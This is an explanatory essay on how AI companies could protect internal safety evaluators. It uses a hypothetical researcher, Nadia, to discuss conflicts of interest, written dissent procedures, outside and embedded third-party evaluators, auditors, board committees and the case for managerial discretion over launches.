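An executive's job title matters less than whom the executive answers to and what else the job includes. Meta told the Future of Life Institute that it was developing a procedure under which reports of catastrophic risk would go to its governance staff, its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk. If the Chief AI Officer is also responsible for releasing models, every such report will reach someone with a strong interest in the launch. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a clearer division for a government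 AI project, with one team estimating the risks and another managing them.

Separating evaluators from developers can also make testing harder. Evaluators need the latest model, the right software and informal advice from the model's developers, who may be less willing to provide these if they think of evaluators as inspectors. A company could partly address this by guaranteeing a minimum testing period and computing budget before each launch.

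Even if Nadia's manager is sympathetic, her pay and promotion may depend on the launch team. Many promotion panels ask colleagues for comments, and her colleagues are the people whose product she delayed. A company could exclude those comments from the decision, or ask reviewers to grade her methods without telling them whether the result was welcome. In Gujarat, linking auditors' pay to accuracy seems to have helped, but this requires that an outside team can repeat the measurements.

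Nadia's shares are harder to separate from the launch. If her finding delays the product and the share price falls by 5%, her $1.6 million grant loses $80,000 in value, whoever sets her bonus. Paying evaluators more in cash and less in shares would reduce this conflict. Many would want a higher salary in exchange, because they would gain less if the company did well.

### Making sure a dissent reaches the person who decides

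Someone could still cut Nadia's finding to two lines before it reaches the board. The company would prevent this if it recorded her objection in her own words and couldn't launch until the decision-maker had read it and answered it in writing. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a similar written procedure for its staff, though an answer may come after the action they objected to.

A dated record also helps Nadia if the company later dismisses her. It shows what she warned about and who knew, so her manager can't easily claim that she expressed only a vague worry. But it also identifies her to the most powerful person in the company. By the reporting inequality, the record makes her warning more likely to change the decision, and it may also make retaliation more likely. It therefore works best when that person doesn't control her pay.

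When California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure as a public benefit corporation, they required its directors to consider only the company's mission when making safety and security decisions, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that monitors the agreement. Directors who read an evaluator's dissent would therefore have to ignore what a delay would cost shareholders, which is unusual for a company board. This duty helps an evaluator only if the directors see her objection in time and make the decision themselves instead of leaving it to the chief executive.

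### Evaluation by outsiders

An outside evaluator can protect a researcher by reaching the same finding. A manager could dismiss one employee as "difficult", but would struggle to explain away the same result from two teams that had never met.

Having an outside team repeat a researcher's test carries some risk for her too. Suppose there is an 80% chance that her finding is sound. The team, if it has good access, would confirm a sound finding 90% of the time and a mistaken one 10% of the time. If the team confirms her result, the chance that she was right rises to 97%. If it doesn't, the chance falls to 31%, and her manager has a fair reason to doubt her work.

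Suppose the team has only a few days, so it would confirm a sound finding just half the time. If it fails to confirm Nadia's result, there is still a 69% chance that she was right, but her manager could present the failure as proof that she was wrong. She therefore has an interest in how much access outsiders get.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in its *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) that its members use outside assessments "where appropriate" to complement their own, which leaves each company to decide when it needs one. The Future of Life Institute asked companies about the terms of such assessments.

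| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the evaluator | The company | The company, after checking for conflicts of interest | The company |
| Who pays | Provides free use of its models, and reports no financial ties to METR or two government institutes | The company, whatever the evaluator concludes | – |
| Who may publish | Evaluators need approval for findings from before the release | The company publishes its own summary | Evaluators, after the company's review |

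METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models, and the government institutes are American and British. OpenAI also named five other non-government organisations that had tested GPT-5.5, its model at the time, but did not list any of them as having no financial ties. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each make the final decision on what their own model documentation includes about outside tests. Evaluators can publish freely about tests they run on an OpenAI model after its release, but those tests come too late to influence the launch.

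The institute's reviewers reasonably treat payment by the developer as a limit on independence, but someone has to pay for careful work. METR didn't directly test GPT-5.5, partly because it lacked the capacity. AI companies could pay into a central fund, like the one in Gujarat, and let an outside body appoint evaluators for a fixed term.

The survey had no question about who could remove an evaluator, although the company can presumably stop providing the model. An evaluator can understand this without being threatened. If her firm tests models for four companies and one stops inviting it, the firm loses a quarter of its access, and the other three companies may notice why.

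OpenAI also said that outsiders finished their tests after it had begun to use the model widely within the company. Nadia's finding would still be the only warning during that period.

### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to embedded third-party evaluators, who work inside a company instead of testing a nearly finished model. OpenAI already had a pilot with METR to assess certain risks regularly over a longer period.

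Embedding evaluators could help when a company weakens a finding without lying. An embedded evaluator might see that Nadia got two days for a test that needed two weeks, or that someone had moved her worst result to an appendix. A tester who receives only the model would have no way of knowing about either.

An evaluator who works inside the company also faces new pressures. The evaluator sees the same people every day, relies on them for information and may hope to work for the company, as banking analysts may hope to work for the banks they cover. Fixed terms and a waiting period before the evaluator could take a job at the company would reduce these pressures.

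An embedded evaluator's independence depends on her contract. A company that selects her, pays her and can dismiss her at any time has much the same power over her as over Nadia. She would be safer if an outside body appointed her and had to approve her removal. She also needs the right to publish at least her conclusion, or to give it to a regulator, when the company disagrees with it. Otherwise, the company could suppress her finding as easily as an employee's.

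The White House accord, a voluntary agreement with large AI companies, calls for outside auditors and board committees. An auditor usually checks whether a company followed its own rules. If those rules allow the chief executive to overrule a safety researcher, the auditor can see this happen and still report that the company complied.

An auditor could do more for safety evaluators by examining how their company treats them. For instance, the auditor could compare an evaluator's original report with the one the board received, and compare the evaluator's budget before and after an unwelcome finding. If the budget was cut, the manager who cut it would have to explain why to someone outside the company.

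A board committee could ask for this information and protect the auditor who supplies it. Its members need enough time and technical help to understand the disagreement, and they shouldn't owe their seats to the executive they oversee. A committee that chooses the auditor itself would be harder to mislead than one that accepts the chief executive's choice.

### The case for leaving managers free to decide

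AI companies have a good reason to keep some findings confidential, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into networks could help someone do the same. OpenAI distinguishes between raising concerns and revealing trade secrets. According to The Information, several AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have lobbied against legislation that would protect whistleblowers, on the grounds that trade secrets might leak, although Anthropic publicly endorsed SB 53.

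Confidentiality justifies removing details, but not letting the company rewrite the conclusion. OpenAI reviewed METR's report on one of OpenAI's models before publication, and METR said publicly that the review hadn't changed its conclusions or tone. An embedded evaluator could have the same right to disclose how the company's review changed a report, so that readers would know whether the company had removed confidential details or criticism.

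Managers may also worry about frivolous objections. If a company's evaluators filed 20 formal dissents a year, and a panel of three spent seven and a half days on each, the average length of a review in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's recent trial, the reviews would take 450 working days, or the time of about two full-time employees. A large AI company can afford that. Repeated delays to a launch would cost much more, so the panel should be able to reject a weak objection quickly, as long as it gives its reasons. If an evaluator files many weak objections, her employer can legitimately treat them as evidence about her judgement.

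The strongest argument for discretion is that someone has to decide whether to launch. Evaluators look for dangers, and it isn't their job to weigh them against benefits such as a medical discovery or a better defence against hackers. If every dissent could stop a launch, the most cautious person in the company would decide for everyone. None of the protections described here would give dissenters that power. The chief executive could still overrule Nadia, but would have to do it openly and couldn't then cut her pay.

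The Future of Life Institute's recommendations go further and would stop OpenAI's leadership from overriding the company's Safety Advisory Group. Any evaluator's finding that the group accepted would then have much more force. But OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group, at least under the 2025 rules, so executives who couldn't reject its advice would have more reason to choose members who rarely gave unwelcome advice. To prevent this, the board would also have to take over the appointments.
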